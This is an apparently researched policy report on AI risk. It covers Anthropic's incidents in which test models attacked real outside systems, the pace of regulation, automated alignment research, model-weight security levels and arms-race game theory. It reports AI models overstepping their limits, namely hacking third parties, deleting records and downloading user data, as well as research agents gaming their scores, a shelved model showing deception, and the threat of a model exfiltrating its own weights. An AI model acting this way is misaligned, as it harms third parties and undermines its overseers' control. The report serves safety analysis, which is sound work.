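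All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on a target machine. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the setup and left the connection open. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

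| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to access a real security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company for the fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
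| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. |

At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that got in the way of their task and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise.

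Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. Its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic deliberately recreated this rare situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A few runs of such a test would have exposed the problem before release, while thousands more runs of the old tests might have found nothing.

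Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August, about seven months later, when it had already released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The first remedies took far less time. By the end of August, the company had strengthened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the September analysis.

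The incidents are weaker evidence that faster progress makes models less safe. Anthropic did not trace them to a rushed release, and believes they would not have happened if the partner had cut off internet access as planned. That ordinary precaution protects against old and new models alike, but it is not enough on its own, because many useful tasks require internet access. In a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

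The next models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also did better, taking severely harmful action about 30% of the time in the rebuilt exercise. That is still a high rate for attacks on someone outside the exercise. These models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the earlier behaviour, but suspects that changes in training explain the improvement.

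### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars worried about laws lagging behind technology long before today's AI models existed. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert edited a 2011 book on the subject, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. A legislature has to gather evidence, draft a bill, negotiate, vote, give companies time to comply and set up an enforcer. Many of these steps follow fixed schedules that don't get shorter when technology advances faster.

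David Collingridge described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster would not solve this problem, because legislators still wouldn't know early on which laws to pass.

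Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, people may be harmed first. Faster progress leaves less time between when a danger is understood and when it is widespread. Better tests could help by producing evidence sooner, which should lead to faster and more confident decisions, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

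The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act set no specific duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Now that the Act is in force, the Centre for Future Generations worries that it was premature, is difficult to amend and may not suit the way AI develops. The Act and some other rules single out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and these thresholds do not count that computing.

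### From proposal to enforcement

The table sets four laws beside OpenAI's newest main model at each date.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the EU AI Act | GPT-3 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 53 | o1 |
| March 2025 | New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act | GPT-4.5 |
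| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | GPT-5.2 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | GPT-5.6 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | GPT-5.6 |
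| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect | GPT-6.2 Astra or later |
| 2028 | Illinois's annual independent audits begin | Unknown |

The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement, which the think tank BISI dates to 2 August 2026 in its commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026*. SB 53 took about a year, and the RAISE Act will have taken 22 months. California had a head start from SB 1047, a stricter bill that its governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years.

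So law-making has sped up by more than METR's doubling time has fallen, which is evidence against the premise that response times can't keep up. But this comparison overstates the improvement, because the AI Act regulates many uses of AI in 27 countries, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Even in the one year SB 53 took, task length would double about four times at METR's 89-day rate for recent models, a 16-fold increase.

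The American laws deal with fast progress by leaving the technical details to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A company can revise its framework for each new model, so the law doesn't have to change. The AI Act's code of practice relies on such frameworks too.

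That makes the law only as good as the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would get 54%. Several frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But vague commitments are hard to enforce, and a company can loosen its framework as quickly as it can update it.

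Later laws add stricter duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A shorter reporting deadline saves days, but it doesn't reduce the months that pass before a company notices the incident.

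Incidents can also speed up the response. The Centre for Future Generations thinks meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force leaders to act. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their models had attacked outside systems. The investigations would begin four months after the Commission gained its powers and more than five and a half years after it proposed the law. Governments can act even faster without a new law. The US government shut down Fable 5 three days after its release, though on disputed evidence. Such responses still come after the damage or the scare, and officials in a hurry may choose the wrong remedy.

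### AI that does safety research

AI could shorten the response time by doing some of the safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the best test so far, in which AI agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they could not see the test questions. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

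The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by improving results on only the easiest tests.

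The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents had never optimised for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures that the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost about $130 in that time, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for a person who used all eight hours.

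The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. They also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but a more deceptive model might be harder to catch.

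In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's full training. If each generation can do much of the alignment work on the next, safety research could speed up along with AI. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it could not show whether the training had missed or caused others.

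Even very fast research can't remove the other parts of a response. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months, of which nine go on research and three on approval and installation. If AI makes the research *k* times faster, the total is

*R* = 9/*k* + 3 months

When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, *R* must fall to about 6.2 months to keep the gap constant, so research has to become almost three times faster. If the doubling time fell to 1.5 months, *R* would have to be under 2.6 months, which is impossible because *R* includes a three-month delay that faster research can't shorten. The three-month figure is an assumption, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, find that distribution, integration, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay existing fixes or prevent their use.

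AI also speeds up capability research. If it halves both the response time and the doubling time, the gap stays the same. Chen and colleagues expect AI to speed up capability research more, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas against fixed tests, but they have nothing to optimise where no test exists. Even with a test, a failure that appears only after days of independent work takes many long runs to observe.

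Someone then has to judge which research is promising, and AI is still poor at that. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. A majority vote of thirteen independent judges, each 60% accurate, would match one person, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Models' judgement of safety research has not yet improved with their general capability. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

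### Releases that wait

A developer can also close the gap by holding back a model until it is safe enough. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

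This is good evidence that safety tests can stop the release of a commercially valuable model, even in a competitive market. But the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, so customers got a new model about two to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it could decide differently if a rival were about to overtake it. Shelving a release also does not stop the company from working on more capable models in-house.

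Anthropic says alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and it supports a coordinated, verifiable way to pace frontier development. Coordination would reduce how far developers fall behind rivals by waiting, but it depends on those rivals, including foreign ones, agreeing to the same limits.

### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premise is that people respond to a problem only after it has appeared. Anthropic tested for the failure in its exercises only after real organisations had suffered from it, and EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models to a law they had already started work on. Capability thresholds are meant to ensure that safeguards are ready in advance, but they work only for dangers someone has foreseen.

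The evidence is weakest for the premise that safety work can't speed up. AI agents now find remedies for measurable failures in hours, and American states have passed narrow laws much faster than the EU passed its broad one. The slow parts are noticing an unfamiliar failure, judging work that has no simple test, and getting institutions to adopt a remedy. Developers do sometimes wait, though so far for weeks rather than years. Some old safeguards, such as physically disconnecting a network, still work on new models, while others, such as benchmarks, become less useful over time.

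Annex B's link between capability and security is therefore most convincing when progress is fast, new failures are hard to measure and developers who delay fall behind their competitors. Take-Off, the British scenario with an arms race and a model that conceals its goals, meets all three conditions. If equally capable AI arrived more slowly, or its developers had agreed to wait for one another, a scenario could reasonably have a much higher security score.

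## Protecting model weights as their value rises

Delaying a model until it is safe, or selling it with classifiers that block dangerous requests, protects the public only while the developer controls the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers without classifiers or monitoring. Scenarios therefore need to treat weight security separately from the UK framework's security axis.

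A more capable model is worth more to thieves, so richer and more skilled ones will try to steal its weights. A developer that leaves its defences unchanged therefore becomes less secure as its models improve.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND and the standard work on the subject, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of using a stolen one. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, or internal layout, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. By 2024, RAND could already point to one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable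 one, neither of which could be undone.

How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on the models it can already use. If an equally good open model exists, the weights are worth little. If the length of task that AI can automate doubles every 3.6 months, the theft multiplies the length a thief can automate by about three if it is six months behind, and by 32 if it is 18 months behind. Restricting access to a model can make it a more attractive target, because fewer people have anything comparable. The most valuable targets may be in-house models that nobody outside the company has seen.

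Theft of a model's weights removes the owner's lead and the model's safeguards at once, and the owner cannot recall the stolen copy. Theft can therefore change a scenario abruptly, as in AI 2027, where China steals the weights of a leading American model.

A thief that steals a model's weights may still fall behind the owner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting know-how, cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief that took only the weights and found no improvements of its own would, after a year, need about 2.8 times as much computing power as the owner for the same performance (2^(12/8)). A thief that also learned the owner's methods could continue from where the owner was.

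Methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. A method may be simple enough to explain in one conversation, and it also exists in code, documents and the memories of employees who might change jobs. A developer could secure its weights very well and still lose much of its lead if employees discuss its methods with outsiders.

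### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including unknown software flaws, bribery, extortion, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The researchers then estimated which attackers could use each method and which protections would stop them.

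| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
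| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disloyal employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups | Very limited access to weights, monitoring for insider threats, attacks by hired expert teams | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material | 8 |

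The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. If they fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about half an hour over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the hardware lets out only a megabyte a second, copying takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Text answers take up little space, so the limit might not affect customers much. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, but others said it would fail and severely hinder legitimate use.

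Layers of security help because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If the layers fail independently and an attacker has an even chance against each, it gets through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server, or an administrator with access to several layers, could defeat them all at once.

The requirements for the upper security levels are less certain than those for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. For the strongest attackers, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. There are few public examples to settle this disagreement, because most attacks of this kind never become known, according to the national security experts RAND consulted.

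### Tying protection to capability

Companies' safety frameworks are supposed to raise protection as models improve. Ideally, according to Stelling and colleagues, a framework pairs two thresholds, so that if measured risk reaches one, measured protection must reach the other. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does this using RAND's security levels.

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
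|---|---|
| Give a first stage of significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | SL2 |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 |

Research abilities call for more protection here than even the ability to help build weapons. A model that can automate AI research could help a thief develop many other abilities, including those needed for weapons and hacking, and it is what a rival state would want most. But SL2 looks low for a model that helps with weapons, because by RAND's definitions it can't be expected to stop well-resourced terrorist groups. The recommendation would be easier to defend if those groups could soon get similar help from another model.

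Google recommends some of its security levels only if the whole field adopts them. If one company spends heavily on protecting a dangerous model while a competitor leaves an equally dangerous one exposed, thieves will take the competitor's. The careful company will have spent money and slowed its work while making the public hardly any safer. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American security cannot keep those models' abilities scarce.

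This argument works when several developers have similar models. If a company is a year ahead, thieves can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, so protecting its weights is valuable even if no other company follows. The condition that others follow also gives every company a reason to wait. Stelling and colleagues find that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

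Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, below the "Critical" threshold. In preliminary tests before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. These ratings determine which safeguards OpenAI needs, but outsiders also need to know which attackers those safeguards can stop. A shared scale such as RAND's makes the level of protection easier to compare.

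### The levels developers have reached

Developers don't normally publish their security level, partly because details would help attackers. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3 (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A speaker at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI later estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 (*Security*, talk).

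The latest evidence comes from security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below SL3, based on the same Financial Times report. In either case, a capable state could probably steal their weights.

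Anthropic disputes the reviews and says that RAND conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to an exact score, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures in the table. But Anthropic itself reached a similar conclusion about state attackers. As Faisal reports, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was inadequate. It put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, "out of scope" for its current protections, and added that no frontier developer could withstand such attackers.

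If both accounts are right, the best-known developers have gained about one security level in a little over two years. At METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete grew more than 60-fold over the same period. The two scales have no common unit, so this doesn't prove that protection is falling behind. Google's table allows a more direct comparison. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think companies will probably prefer AI researchers to human ones sometime in 2027. If they are right, and Google's recommendation is sound, developers have about a year to get from roughly SL3 to SL4.

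### Why strong protection takes years

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought that some of the necessary measures might take around five years, until about 2029. Developers can meet much of SL1 to SL3 by buying existing products and hiring experts, but the top levels need things that nobody sells yet or that take a long time to build.

No product yet offers a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and answers requests without ever releasing them. Banks and governments already protect encryption keys with similar devices, but a frontier model is far larger than a key and needs many powerful chips working together. Developers can also use "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects data even while a chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, though in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use with AI.

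Preparing buildings and vetting staff cause further delay. Isolated storage may require a developer to redesign its data centres, and retrofitting one that already serves customers is harder than planning a new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded facilities, government-standard background checks and control over suppliers among the measures at the top security levels for protecting know-how. A company can't put these measures in place in the month that its model crosses a threshold, and the researchers advise companies that may eventually need them to start planning now.

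Strong protection also slows research for as long as it is in place. At SL5, everyone who approaches the weights needs supervision, and engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Some of RAND's experts wanted to authorise at most a few dozen people to access the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers can still do much of their work through restricted software that doesn't expose the weights, which limits the slowdown. Protecting know-how disrupts research more, because it means limiting what colleagues tell one another and where they travel.

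A simple calculation shows why a company in a close race might put this off. Suppose that strong security slows research by a fraction *s*, which costs 12*s* months of progress a year. Suppose also that it lowers the yearly chance of theft by *q*, and that a theft would wipe out the company's whole lead of *L* months. If the company cares only about its lead, the security is worth having when

*qL* > 12*s*

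If security measures slow a company by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. A company that leads by three months should accept this only if the measures lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, while ten points are enough for a company that leads by a year. Tight competition therefore weakens the incentive to protect weights, even though a theft would be just as dangerous for everyone else.

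The formula leaves out the harm to the public because the company doesn't bear most of it. This is the main argument for government involvement. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in industry and government, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important priority. The paper also recommends public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially, and sharing classified intelligence about threats. (Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations.)

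*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force that hopes to shorten the wait. It is building prototypes and trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies can adopt. If it succeeds, each company would have less to invent, but constructing the buildings, running background checks and persuading a company to accept slower research would still take time.

### AI as burglar and guard

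RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so the protection needed for a given level changes when attackers improve. AI is quickly making attackers more capable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

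By December, AISI had tested models on a much harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the target systems in every run they completed, without human help, even though AISI had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, so the test is fairly relevant to an AI developer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate sections for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The models received only the goal of gaining control of the research section, and did original security research to achieve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours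 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and a Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Unlike most companies' networks, the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. AISI did not test whether the models could steal terabytes of weights from a developer that was watching for attacks.

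Even so, the test weakens an assumption behind SL3. In 2024, RAND could distinguish crime syndicates from state hackers partly by their skill and the number of experts they could assign to one target. If a few hundred dollars buys a day of original security research, a syndicate can attempt attacks that once needed a state's resources. Criminals can't use Astra without its safeguards, but open models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. If that lag holds, an open model might match Astra by around April 2027. A company with only the measures on RAND's SL3 list might then no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

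AI can help the defenders too. Gekker and colleagues recommend using it to write more secure code and to audit systems on a large scale. An AI developer is better placed to do this than most organisations because it has its best model before anyone else, can let the model read all of its internal code, and can fix a flaw without publishing the change. A thief usually has to attack from outside with an older model. The long runs on Zero Energy also suggest that active defenders could make a large difference, since 15 hours gives a security team plenty of time to respond if it detects the intruder early.

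This advantage is greatest against attacks on software. A model that is good at finding bugs doesn't make background checks faster, and a bribed employee may be able to steal weights without exploiting a bug. A developer that uses AI to fix its software may therefore mainly lead thieves to target its staff instead. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered attacks through people and careless procedures highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states.

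AI may also weaken some of the tools that defenders rely on. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. RAND's protections for weights include encryption from SL1 upwards. The discoveries are also worth stealing, which gives spies another reason to break into the companies that made them.

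The model itself may become a threat to the computers that hold it. Gekker and colleagues want developers to study how an advanced system might attack its own hosting infrastructure. A model that runs inside the company's network, writes the company's code and has login credentials already has much of the access that an outside thief would have to gain. Limits on outgoing data would hinder a model trying to copy its own weights as well as a spy trying to steal them. In this case, better weight security also improves control over AI, so it raises security in the British sense too.

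### What secrecy costs

Some measures that stop thieves also keep out people who should be able to check a company's work. Independent testers need access to a model before its release, often with the safeguards off, as AISI had for Zero Energy. Belfield expects some official tests to require the weights themselves. Each extra copy or connection gives a thief another way in. Outside organisations also make mistakes, and one partner's error let Anthropic's models reach the internet during tests.

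A developer can reduce this conflict by inviting testers into its secure facility, or by letting them use the model through an interface that never reveals the weights. Both arrangements protect the weights well but leave the developer in charge of the equipment, so testers have to trust that they are examining the right model and that nobody has hidden anything from them. A government laboratory with strong security could hold a copy instead, but few countries have one that could resist a determined state.

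Secrecy inside a company has a similar drawback. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires, the central principle for protecting know-how. This limits what one spy can take, but it also makes an honest employee less likely to notice a dangerous experiment or a secret project for a political ally. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Stronger protection against theft makes those uses harder for outsiders to see, so the law would have to give inspectors protected access or whistleblowers a protected way to report.

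Protecting weights is hardest under international agreements, because the inspectors may come from the state that a developer most fears will steal them. Belfield discusses one way for an auditor to check whether chips are in use without learning what they are computing. The auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. States could use this method to enforce a limit on the size of training runs while keeping their weights secret. It would not show whether a model is safe or what it can do, so an agreement on those points would still require someone to examine the model.

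## Why rising capability can divide states or bring them to agree

Rival states will accept inspectors only if they want an agreement. Annex B of the UK framework predicts that higher capability will make them less likely to want one, because it drives arms races. But the annex's entry on cooperation says that powerful AI might prompt states to work together. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when each effect is stronger.

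### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple five-rule model of teams that each want to be first to build a very powerful AI.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which here means how good the team is at building AI, not how good its AI is. Chance puts each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
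3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works as planned with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

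Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore overtake if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to do this:

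*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*

For example, suppose that complete safety would delay a project by ten months, so each month of lead counts as 0.1, and that enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's success at half its own. A leader that is one month ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so it spends two months on precautions and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The second team could win by spending just under one month on precautions, but its chance of success would then be just under 10%, and the leader's 20% chance is already worth as much to it as a 10% chance of its own. If the leader spent a third month on precautions, the second team would overtake it. A leader that is four months ahead can choose 0.8, which cuts the risk of disaster to 20%.

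| Lead | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 90% |
| 4 months | 20% | 60% |

If both teams became better at building AI by the same amount, the lead would stay the same and so would the risk. But the risk would fall a great deal if precautions took less time. If complete safety took five months instead of ten, a one-month lead would count as 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

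The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table shows the average risk of disaster as a percentage, calculated with the paper's formulas for *µ* = 2. At that value, capabilities vary by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
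| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the risk because teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that knows nothing has less reason to think so. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, for instance, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust-building that would lower enmity.

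The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, that nobody can leave the race, and that there is only one prize. But it helps show which variable Annex B's argument concerns. More powerful AI could raise enmity, because losing to a rival is worse if the rival's AI can do more, but it doesn't directly change the lead or the number of rivals.

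Researchers disagree about how much worse off a country would be if it came second in AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In one essay, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear power that comes second in AI can still deter an invasion, and it has less reason to take risks with safety. But in another essay, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of an AI-assisted first strike could start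 a war even if the strike would have failed.

### Two countries and a shared danger

The teams in this race choose only how careful to be, whereas the two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk, both countries tend to accelerate, and neither can safely stop alone, even where both would gain by stopping together. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

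In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, the two countries choose once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising because in many games it helps cooperation by letting players punish a cheat in the next round.

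The result changes when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These dangers could create conditions for the countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Such cooperation is narrower than an agreement to slow down, since rivals can work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists while still racing each other.

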